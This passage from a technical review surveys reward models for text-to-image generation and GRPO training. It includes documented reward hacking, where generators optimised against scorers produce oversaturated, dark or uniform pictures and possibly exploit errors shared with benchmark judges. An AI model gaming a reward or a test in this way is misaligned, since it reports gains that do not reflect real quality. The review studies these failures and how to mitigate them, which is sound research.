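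The Thinking Reward Model doesn't calculate its final score from its checks either. Its instructions make the checklist the main evidence but allow important problems outside the list to change the score. This can compensate for an incomplete list, but two pictures with the same check results can then get different scores.

### Fitting written judgments to human choices

*RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns human choices into training text. A teacher model, Qwen3-VL-32B, receives two pictures and the human choice, and writes reasons for that choice. It then receives the reasons without the choice and has to work out which picture the human chose. About 72% of the texts pass this test, and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, learns to write similar reasons without being given the choice.

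The method follows from a lower bound on the probability of the human choice y, where x is the prompt with its two pictures and z is the written reasons:

log P(y|x) ≥ E_q[ log P(y|x, z) ] − KL( q(z|x, y) ‖ P(z|x) )

Here q is the teacher and P is the smaller model, and only the teacher is given the choice. The first term is high when the choice can be predicted from the reasons, which is what the filter selects for. The second term is small when the smaller model writes much the same reasons as the teacher, which is the aim of the last step.

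RationalRewards, the resulting model, scored 64.2% on MMRB2's text-to-image pairs and 70.3% on its editing pairs. A model trained on the same amount of the teacher's text, but without the human choices to guide it, scored 57.4% and 65.6%. Its text-to-image score was lower than the 59.4% Qwen3-VL-8B scored before this training. As with JRM's shuffled critiques, training on text that isn't tied to the right judgment can make a model worse.

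The Thinking Reward Model instead learns from preferences through reinforcement learning, after its initial training on written examples. It writes eight evaluations of the preferred picture and eight of the rejected one, without comparing the two. Let s be the score in one evaluation and μ⁺ and μ⁻ the average scores of the preferred and rejected pictures. The evaluation earns a reward of 1 if

s − μ⁻ > m for the preferred picture, or μ⁺ − s > m for the rejected one

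and 0 otherwise. The margin m is 0.05 for generated pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the rejected picture averages 0.60, an evaluation that gives the preferred one 0.70 earns as much as one that gives it 0.95.

A Bradley–Terry reward would keep growing with the gap. In training with one, scores drifted toward the two ends of the scale and no longer reflected small differences. Training with the margin instead raised accuracy on MMRB2 from 65.8% to 67.9% for generated pictures and from 53.0% to 58.2% for edits.

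### What writing costs

Wang, Zang and colleagues timed reinforcement learning of the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 32 GPUs. Each training step took 103 seconds with HPSv3, 124 with UnifiedReward-Think and 143 with UnifiedReward-Flex. A step with PickScore, which is much smaller than HPSv3, took 102 seconds, so the reward model's size seems to matter little. Nearly all of the extra 40 seconds with UnifiedReward-Flex must come from writing out its reasoning and comparing images.

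Comparing pictures in pairs also takes much more computation as the group grows. A group of G pictures needs G(G − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 36 for the nine pictures per prompt in that experiment and 276 for 24. The Thinking Reward Model needs only 24 evaluations for 24 pictures, but it writes a full checklist for each. Its training setup reduces the delay by scoring one batch while the generator draws the next. If drawing took 20 seconds per batch and scoring took 15, ten batches would take 215 seconds instead of 350. The paper doesn't report measured times.

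RationalRewards took up eight of the 16 GPUs used in reinforcement learning. But it can also use its critiques to improve prompts. If any score falls below 3 out of 4, it rewrites the prompt to address the fault, and the generator tries again. This raised the score of the editor FLUX.1 Kontext on ImgEdit-Bench from 3.52 to 4.01, compared with 3.84 after reinforcement learning. Wang, Wei and colleagues don't report a retry with the original prompt, so some of the gain may come simply from having a second attempt.

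JRM can also write critiques for this purpose if its language layer is kept. When OmniGen2 used these critiques to correct its 91 worst edits, their average quality score rose by 2.39. But very bad outputs tend to improve on any second try, so this result should also be compared with a retry without critiques.

The extra computation needed to reason in words seems to add little accuracy when predicting preferences between edits. JRM and RationalRewards both started from Qwen3-VL-8B, and they scored 69.3% and 70.3% respectively on MMRB2. RationalRewards was apparently given both pictures together, which makes the task easier, but it was also trained on far fewer editing pairs.

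The case for reasoning in words is stronger when a condition takes several steps to check. To add up 23 dice in a single pass, a network has to hold every intermediate result in its activations, whereas a model that writes can note each die's value and keep a running total. None of these papers tests such tasks separately.

### Gains in logical reasoning

The closest evidence comes from UniGenBench++, a text-to-image benchmark with a separate score for logical reasoning. The table shows that score for FLUX.1-dev before and after reinforcement learning with different rewards. The first four rows come from tests of UnifiedReward-Flex and the last three from tests of RationalRewards.

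| Reward | Writes reasons | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | no | 24.77 | 29.09 |
| HPSv3 | no | 24.77 | 24.09 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | yes | 24.77 | 41.36 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | yes | 24.77 | 46.59 |
| MultiReward | no | 29.77 | 28.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, without preference training | yes | 29.77 | 33.24 |
| RationalRewards | yes | 29.77 | 40.53 |

All four rewards that write reasons improved logical reasoning, three of them by more than 10 points. The gain from UnifiedReward-Flex may be partly specific to UniGenBench++, because its training prompts also came from that benchmark. The same training raised FLUX.1-dev's overall score by 15 points on UniGenBench++ but only about 7 on GenEval. RationalRewards used prompts from other collections, so its result is better evidence of a general improvement, but RationalRewards helped Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, much less, raising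 its score from 51.59 to 52.88.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of writing reasons first, because the rewards also differ in their networks and training data. A better test would train one network on one set of critiques and compare its rewards with and without written reasons.

RationalRewards also improved results on PICA-Bench, a test of physically realistic editing. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Image-Edit's score for reflections from 49.07 to 60.71, but its score for cause and effect rose only from 42.62 to 45.85. Wang, Wei and colleagues didn't run this test with a reward that outputs only a number, so we can't tell whether the written reasons caused the gains.

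### Do the written reasons determine the score?

A model that writes from left to right can't base a score on words it writes afterward. Written reasoning therefore can't affect the scores of JRM, which writes nothing, or of RewardDance as used in reinforcement learning.

It also complicates the case for RationalRewards. Wang, Wei and colleagues argue that having to justify a score first makes it harder to inflate. But in their format for single pictures, each score comes before its own justification. The first score follows only a short account of the request, though later scores can draw on earlier justifications. The filter on the training texts doesn't settle the question either, because the teacher sees both the scores and the reasons and could recover the human choice from the scores alone.

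UnifiedReward-Flex and the Thinking Reward Model write their criteria before the final verdict, so the criteria can influence it. UnifiedReward-Flex provides some indirect evidence that they do. Part of its training used pairs of evaluations that both picked the right winner, and taught it to prefer the better-reasoned one. Adding these pairs raised its accuracy on MMRB2 from 68.4% to 69.2%, although the extra training data may have helped regardless of the reasoning. The Thinking Reward Model paper doesn't report results for a version without the checklist.

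A researcher could test directly whether the score depends on the written reasons by changing them while keeping the picture the same. For example, they could replace "the kettle is black" with "the kettle is white" in a half-finished critique and let the model complete it. If the score stayed the same, the model must have based it on something else. None of the five papers reports such a test.

Even reasons that determine the score can be false. The texts that RationalRewards' filter rejected included descriptions of things that weren't in the picture, such as a sunset. A reward model that relies on such a description will reach the wrong score. GenOlympiad therefore has its judge confirm boxes and lines on the picture before any code computes a conclusion.

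## What happens when generators are optimised against these scores?

A scoring error that barely affects a benchmark can dominate a generator's output after training. Suppose a generator's pictures for one prompt are all equally good, but one in 1,000 is oversaturated and the scorer rates it one point too high. On a test set of such pictures, the error affects 0.1% of the scores. Best-of-n selection from ten pictures would choose an oversaturated one about 1% of the time. But ideal training with β = 0.1 multiplies the probability of an oversaturated picture by about 22,000 relative to the others, so about 96% of the trained generator's pictures would be oversaturated.

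Good agreement with human judgments on a fixed test set is weak evidence that a score is safe to train on. The test set contains images that existing generators tend to make, but training shifts the generator toward images the scorer overrates, including kinds that were too rare to appear in the test set. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the reward rises without a matching rise in the quality it was meant to measure.

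### How GRPO trains an image generator

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method that developers first used on language models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted it to flow-matching generators, which turn noise into a picture in steps, much as diffusion models do. These generators normally follow a fixed path, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. GRPO needs random variation along the way, so Liu and colleagues add noise at each step and adjust the rest of the update to keep the overall distribution of pictures unchanged. Training then repeats four steps:

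1. The generator makes a group of G pictures for one prompt.
2. The scorer gives each picture a reward Rᵢ.
3. The program converts each reward into an advantage, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the group.
4. An update makes the denoising steps behind pictures with positive advantages more probable, and those behind the others less probable. A cap limits the size of each update, and a KL penalty discourages drift from the original generator.

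If four pictures earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Only the finished picture is scored, so every denoising step that produced it gets the same advantage, and the update doesn't distinguish the step that put an object in the wrong place from the others.

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval's own detector and colour check as the scorer. For a prompt that asks for N objects, a picture with N̂ objects earns

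1 − | N̂ − N | / N

For colours and positions, a picture gets part of the reward for having the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is also right. These are the generator's GenEval scores.

| Category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The generator also improved on kinds of object and group sizes that were not in its training prompts. When training covered 60 kinds of object, the overall score on 20 other kinds rose from 0.64 to 0.90. When training covered groups of two to four objects, accuracy on groups of five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48.

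Other developers have since matched or slightly beaten the overall result. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a score of 0.97 for the variant TempFlow-GRPO, after 3,800 training steps instead of 5,600. GenEval has drifted from human judgments, so differences this small are weak evidence that one generator is better than another.

### Documented reward hacking

A generator can score 0.95 on GenEval and still produce ugly pictures, because GenEval's rules don't measure appearance. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of removing the KL penalty, and *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes similar failures with two learned scorers. The first three rows of the table come from *Flow-GRPO* and the last two from *Pref-GRPO*. DeQA is a model that rates image quality.

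| Reward | Generator | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval's rules | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | DeQA's rating fell from 4.07 to 2.77 |
| Accuracy of lettering | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | DeQA's rating fell from 4.07 to 3.66 |
| PickScore | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures |
| HPSv2 | FLUX.1-dev | Colours became severely oversaturated from about step 160 |
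| UnifiedReward | FLUX.1-dev | Pictures became unnaturally dark |

With the KL penalty restored, the generator trained on GenEval's rules still reached 0.95, and its DeQA rating was 4.01. The penalty also preserved variety in training against PickScore. But it slowed training, and Liu and colleagues still saw some reward hacking on certain prompts. The penalty applies to harmful and useful changes alike, so a large enough scoring error can still outweigh it.

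Other automatic scores may not expose the problem. After training with HPSv2, FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score fell from 62.9 to 59.3, and its score for attribute binding fell from 42.3 to 34.8. Yet PickScore, ImageReward and a predictor of visual appeal all rated its pictures slightly higher. Those ratings may have been taken before the oversaturation was at its worst. The scorers may also share HPSv2's bias, since PickScore and ImageReward learned from similar human choices. Either way, agreement among preference models is poor evidence that a generator has improved.

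Reward hacking can occur even without retraining the generator. *RewardFlow* (Susladkar, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradients of several rewards to steer each image during generation. It adds a penalty that keeps an edited image close to its source, because strong steering can distort the layout or raise the reward without improving the edit.

### Small score differences and win rates

Wang, Li and colleagues attribute reward hacking partly to step 3 of GRPO. If four similar pictures score 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 and 0.284, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Even if the gaps of 0.001 are only noise in the scorer, they affect training as much as the gaps of 0.2 would. They call this an illusory advantage.

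Their method, Pref-GRPO, replaces the scores with win rates. A VLM, UnifiedReward-Think, compares every pair of pictures in the group, and the reward for picture i is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

wᵢ = (number of wins) / (G − 1)

Wang, Li and colleagues argue that this helps because win rates are spread between 0 and 1 instead of bunched together. That can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO normalises win rates as well. Four pictures in a clear order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which GRPO again turns into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

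Win rates limit the benefit of an extreme score. In a group of eight, a picture that scores far above seven nearly equal ones gets an advantage of about 2.6. With win rates, the best picture gets about 1.5 however large its lead, if the comparisons put all eight in a consistent order. A generator therefore gains nothing from pushing the colours further once a picture wins its comparisons.

One experiment separates the effect of win rates from the effect of a better judge. Wang, Li and colleagues trained one version of FLUX.1-dev on UnifiedReward's scores, a second on win rates calculated from those scores, and a third on UnifiedReward-Think's direct comparisons. The drift towards dark images was much weaker in the second version than in the first, so using win rates seems to make training more stable. But the three versions scored 63.6, 64.3 and 69.5 on UniGenBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro judges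 prompt-following, so most of the improvement in prompt-following came from the better judge.

The comparisons take less time than their number suggests, because many can run at once. Computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 with eight pictures per prompt, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with 16. The method also tolerates some errors. When Wang, Li and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the comparisons, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.9. However, random errors partly cancel out, so they do less harm than a consistent preference for dark pictures.

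### Complete success or partial credit

A reward of 1 for meeting every condition and 0 otherwise matches what a user wants from a compositional prompt, but it gives GRPO no training signal unless a group contains both successes and failures. If a generator gets a prompt entirely right 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success, so all their rewards and advantages are zero. The video model that barely improved at FlowFree under an all-or-nothing reward had this problem.

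Partial credit gives the update different rewards to compare, but it can favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose a generator could learn either of two ways to draw the mug prompt. The first always gets five of the six atoms right and the position of the mugs wrong. The second gets all six right half the time and only three right otherwise. The average reward is 0.83 for the first and 0.75 for the second, so training on the average favours the first, which never satisfies the prompt. Geometric averaging reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

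Another option is to begin with prompts that the generator can already get right. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation*, built a system called CompGen that writes prompts at a chosen level of difficulty. For a scene with O objects, A attributes and R relations, the difficulty is

O · max(1, A/O) · max(1, R/O)

Three objects with six attributes and two relations have a difficulty of 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. CompGen scores each picture by averaging a VLM's answers to separate questions, much like the arithmetic version of Soft-TIFA.

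Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on gradually harder prompts raised its GenEval score from 42% to a peak of 54.6%, compared with 52.1% when the prompts came in random order. The scores slowly declined with longer training.

The range of difficulty in the training prompts mattered far more than their order. Training on all ten levels of difficulty raised the generator's average over five benchmarks from 54.9% to 66.6%. Training only on the three easiest levels lowered it to 40.9%, and training only on the three hardest lowered it to 42.4%. A reward that improves a generator when used with one set of prompts can therefore make it worse when used with another.

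### A gated reward for medical images

A gated reward gives partial credit, but most of it is available only once earlier conditions are met. Flow-GRPO has a simple version, which rewards colours and positions only if the number of objects is right. Tyagi, Prathosh and Mausam (2026) developed a longer chain of gates in *Compositional Reward Models for Conditional Medical Image Generation*. Their generator makes realistic medical images from masks that mark where cells or other structures belong. The images serve as extra training data for diagnostic models.

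For microscope images of cells, the reward checks brightness and colour first, then texture, and then whether a segmentation network can recover the mask from the image. Each check gives a score rₖ from 0 to 1. The total for K checks is

r = (1/K) · Σₖ rₖGₖ, with G₁ = 1 and Gₖ = max( 0.1, r₁ · … · rₖ₋₁ )

The gate Gₖ is the product of all earlier scores, but never less than 0.1. The table works through three invented images.

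| Image | Colour, texture, segmentation | Plain average | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong colour | 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Mediocre throughout | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Wrong structure | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The plain average ranks the image with the wrong colour above the mediocre one, and the gated reward reverses that. But a failure at the last check lowers the gated reward very little, because no later check depends on it. The image with the wrong structure gets the highest gated reward of the three.

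The minimum of 0.1 lets the reward reflect progress on the other checks when one fails. Without it, a colour score of 0 would make the reward 0 whatever the texture. With it, an image that scores 0.9 on the other two checks gets 0.06, and better texture still raises the reward slightly.

Training weakens the gates when every image in a group fails the colour check badly enough. All the later scores are then multiplied by the same factor of 0.1, but Tyagi and colleagues normalise each gated score within the group before adding the scores up, which cancels that factor. Texture and structure then count in full, although the gates should have reduced their weight.

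Tyagi and colleagues tested the rewards by training diagnostic models on a mix of real and generated images, then evaluating them on real images. The tasks were measuring tissue in intestinal biopsies, outlining cells, and classifying skin lesions. The F1 score for lesions gives each diagnosis equal weight.

| Source of the extra images | Biopsy error (%) | Cell overlap | Lesion accuracy (%) | Lesion F1 |
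|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 56.4 | 53.4 | 44.8 |
| Generator before reinforcement learning | 22.2 | 58.3 | 55.8 | 47.3 |
| Trained on one score | 18.9 | 58.9 | 63.0 | 45.5 |
| Trained on the sum | 21.4 | 60.5 | 59.8 | 43.8 |
| Trained on the minimum | 21.6 | 59.1 | 57.7 | 44.9 |
| Trained on the gated reward | 17.2 | 61.5 | 64.0 | 50.1 |

The gated reward did best on every measure. On skin lesions, the other three rewards raised accuracy but lowered F1 compared with the generator before reinforcement learning, so their images probably helped with some diagnoses but hurt performance on others.

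Much of the benefit depends on putting the checks in the right order. For cells, the plain sum scored 60.5, while gated rewards using any of the other five orders scored between 58.0 and 59.9. Experts can often choose an order for medical images. For a text prompt, it makes sense to check that the mugs exist before checking their colour, but there is no obvious reason to check colour before position or the reverse.

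### How the choice of scorer changes the result

Scorers that look similar in a test can produce quite different generators, as with the versions of one reward model trained with and without CrossPairs, or JRM trained with and without critiques. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, compared different types of scorer. They used GRPO to train Janus-Pro-7B, which writes a plan for the picture and then draws it, with four rewards:

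- HPS, a human preference model
- an object detector that checks presence, number and position
- a question-answering model that checks each object with its attributes, as in "a red dog?"
- an outcome reward model, which is a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether the picture matches the whole prompt

The table shows results on T2I-CompBench, with colour, shape and texture averaged as attributes.

| Reward | Attributes | Spatial relations |
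|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.494 | 0.206 |
| HPS | 0.716 | 0.238 |
| Detector | 0.635 | 0.304 |
| Question answering | 0.717 | 0.297 |
| Outcome reward model | 0.682 | 0.330 |
| HPS and detector | 0.724 | 0.319 |
| HPS, detector and question answering | 0.708 | 0.338 |
| All four | 0.675 | 0.280 |

Among single rewards, question answering was best for attributes, though its lead over HPS was negligible. The outcome reward model was best for spatial relations and HPS was worst. The detector improved attributes least, as expected, since it doesn't check them.

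The attribute scores don't show the serious loss of visual quality caused by training on question answering alone. Eight graduate students ranked pictures from four of the trained versions by visual appeal, with 3 points for first place and none for last. The version trained on question answering alone averaged 0.218 points, so it came last at least 78% of the time. T2I-CompBench also uses a question-answering model to score attributes, so it couldn't detect this loss.

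Combining HPS, the detector and question answering produced the most attractive pictures, averaging 2.063 points. Jiang and colleagues argue that a mixture makes it harder to exploit the flaws of any one scorer. But adding the outcome reward model to those three lowered every score on T2I-CompBench. In the *Pref-GRPO* experiments, adding CLIP to HPSv2 reduced the oversaturation without eliminating it.

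Wang, Fu and colleagues instead kept CompGen's questions but changed the VLM that answered them. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, in percent.

| Judge used in training | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 42.1 | 29.9 | 54.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 42.0 | 39.2 | 57.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 49.2 | 37.4 | 64.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 53.9 | 37.7 | 66.6 |
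| LLaVA-1.6, one question for the whole prompt | 44.0 | 36.4 | 61.4 |

Training with more capable judges produced better generators on average, and asking the judge separate questions worked better than asking a single one. Training with InstructBLIP gave no gain on GenEval but the highest score on T2I-CompBench. T2I-CompBench scores attributes partly with BLIP, an earlier model from the same family, so the generator may have learned to exploit errors that the two models share.

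### Whether gains hold under another judge

A gain is more convincing when a scorer not used in training confirms it. Flow-GRPO's gains mostly hold up on such scorers, but they are smaller. On T2I-CompBench++, which has different objects and relations, the trained generator's score for positions in the picture rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and its score for number rose from 0.593 to 0.675. Its score for texture, which the reward didn't measure, fell slightly from 0.734 to 0.724. The position test isn't fully independent because, like the training reward, it applies geometric rules to a detector's boxes. Long prompts may be a harder test. When Tang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on GenEval's rules, its layout score on long prompts fell sharply.

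Pref-GRPO improved FLUX.1-dev on three benchmarks with different judges. The model's score rose from 61.3 to 69.5 on UniGenBench, from 62.9 to 70.5 on GenEval, and from 48.2 to 51.9 on T2I-CompBench. The training prompts came from the same process as UniGenBench's, so the other two results are better evidence of a general improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human majority on 83% of the 400 judgments checked.

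T2I-R1's results are mixed. Its attribute score rose by more than 40% on T2I-CompBench, which also supplied some of its training prompts. But *From "What" to "How"* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists its GenEval score as 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the base model, Janus-Pro-7B, and its counting score fell from 0.59 to 0.53. On WISE, judged by GPT-4o, it improved from 0.35 to 0.54. Most of that gain probably comes from the plan it writes before drawing, because training only the drawing stage helped much less.

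A mixture of rewards can also transfer well. Yan and colleagues trained the same base model with rewards from a detector, question answering and HPSv2, plus separate rewards for the written plan and for how well the picture follows it. Their model scored 0.87 on GenEval overall but only 0.63 on counting, where Flow-GRPO had reached 0.95 with a reward that measured counting directly.

The medical experiments include a stricter test, in which Tyagi and colleagues trained other models with the generated images and scored them on real ones. A generator can't raise those scores just by exploiting errors in the reward, because its images have to help another model learn. However, the models that supplied the rewards had the same design as the models trained afterwards, or a similar one, so the images might be less useful to a different kind of model.
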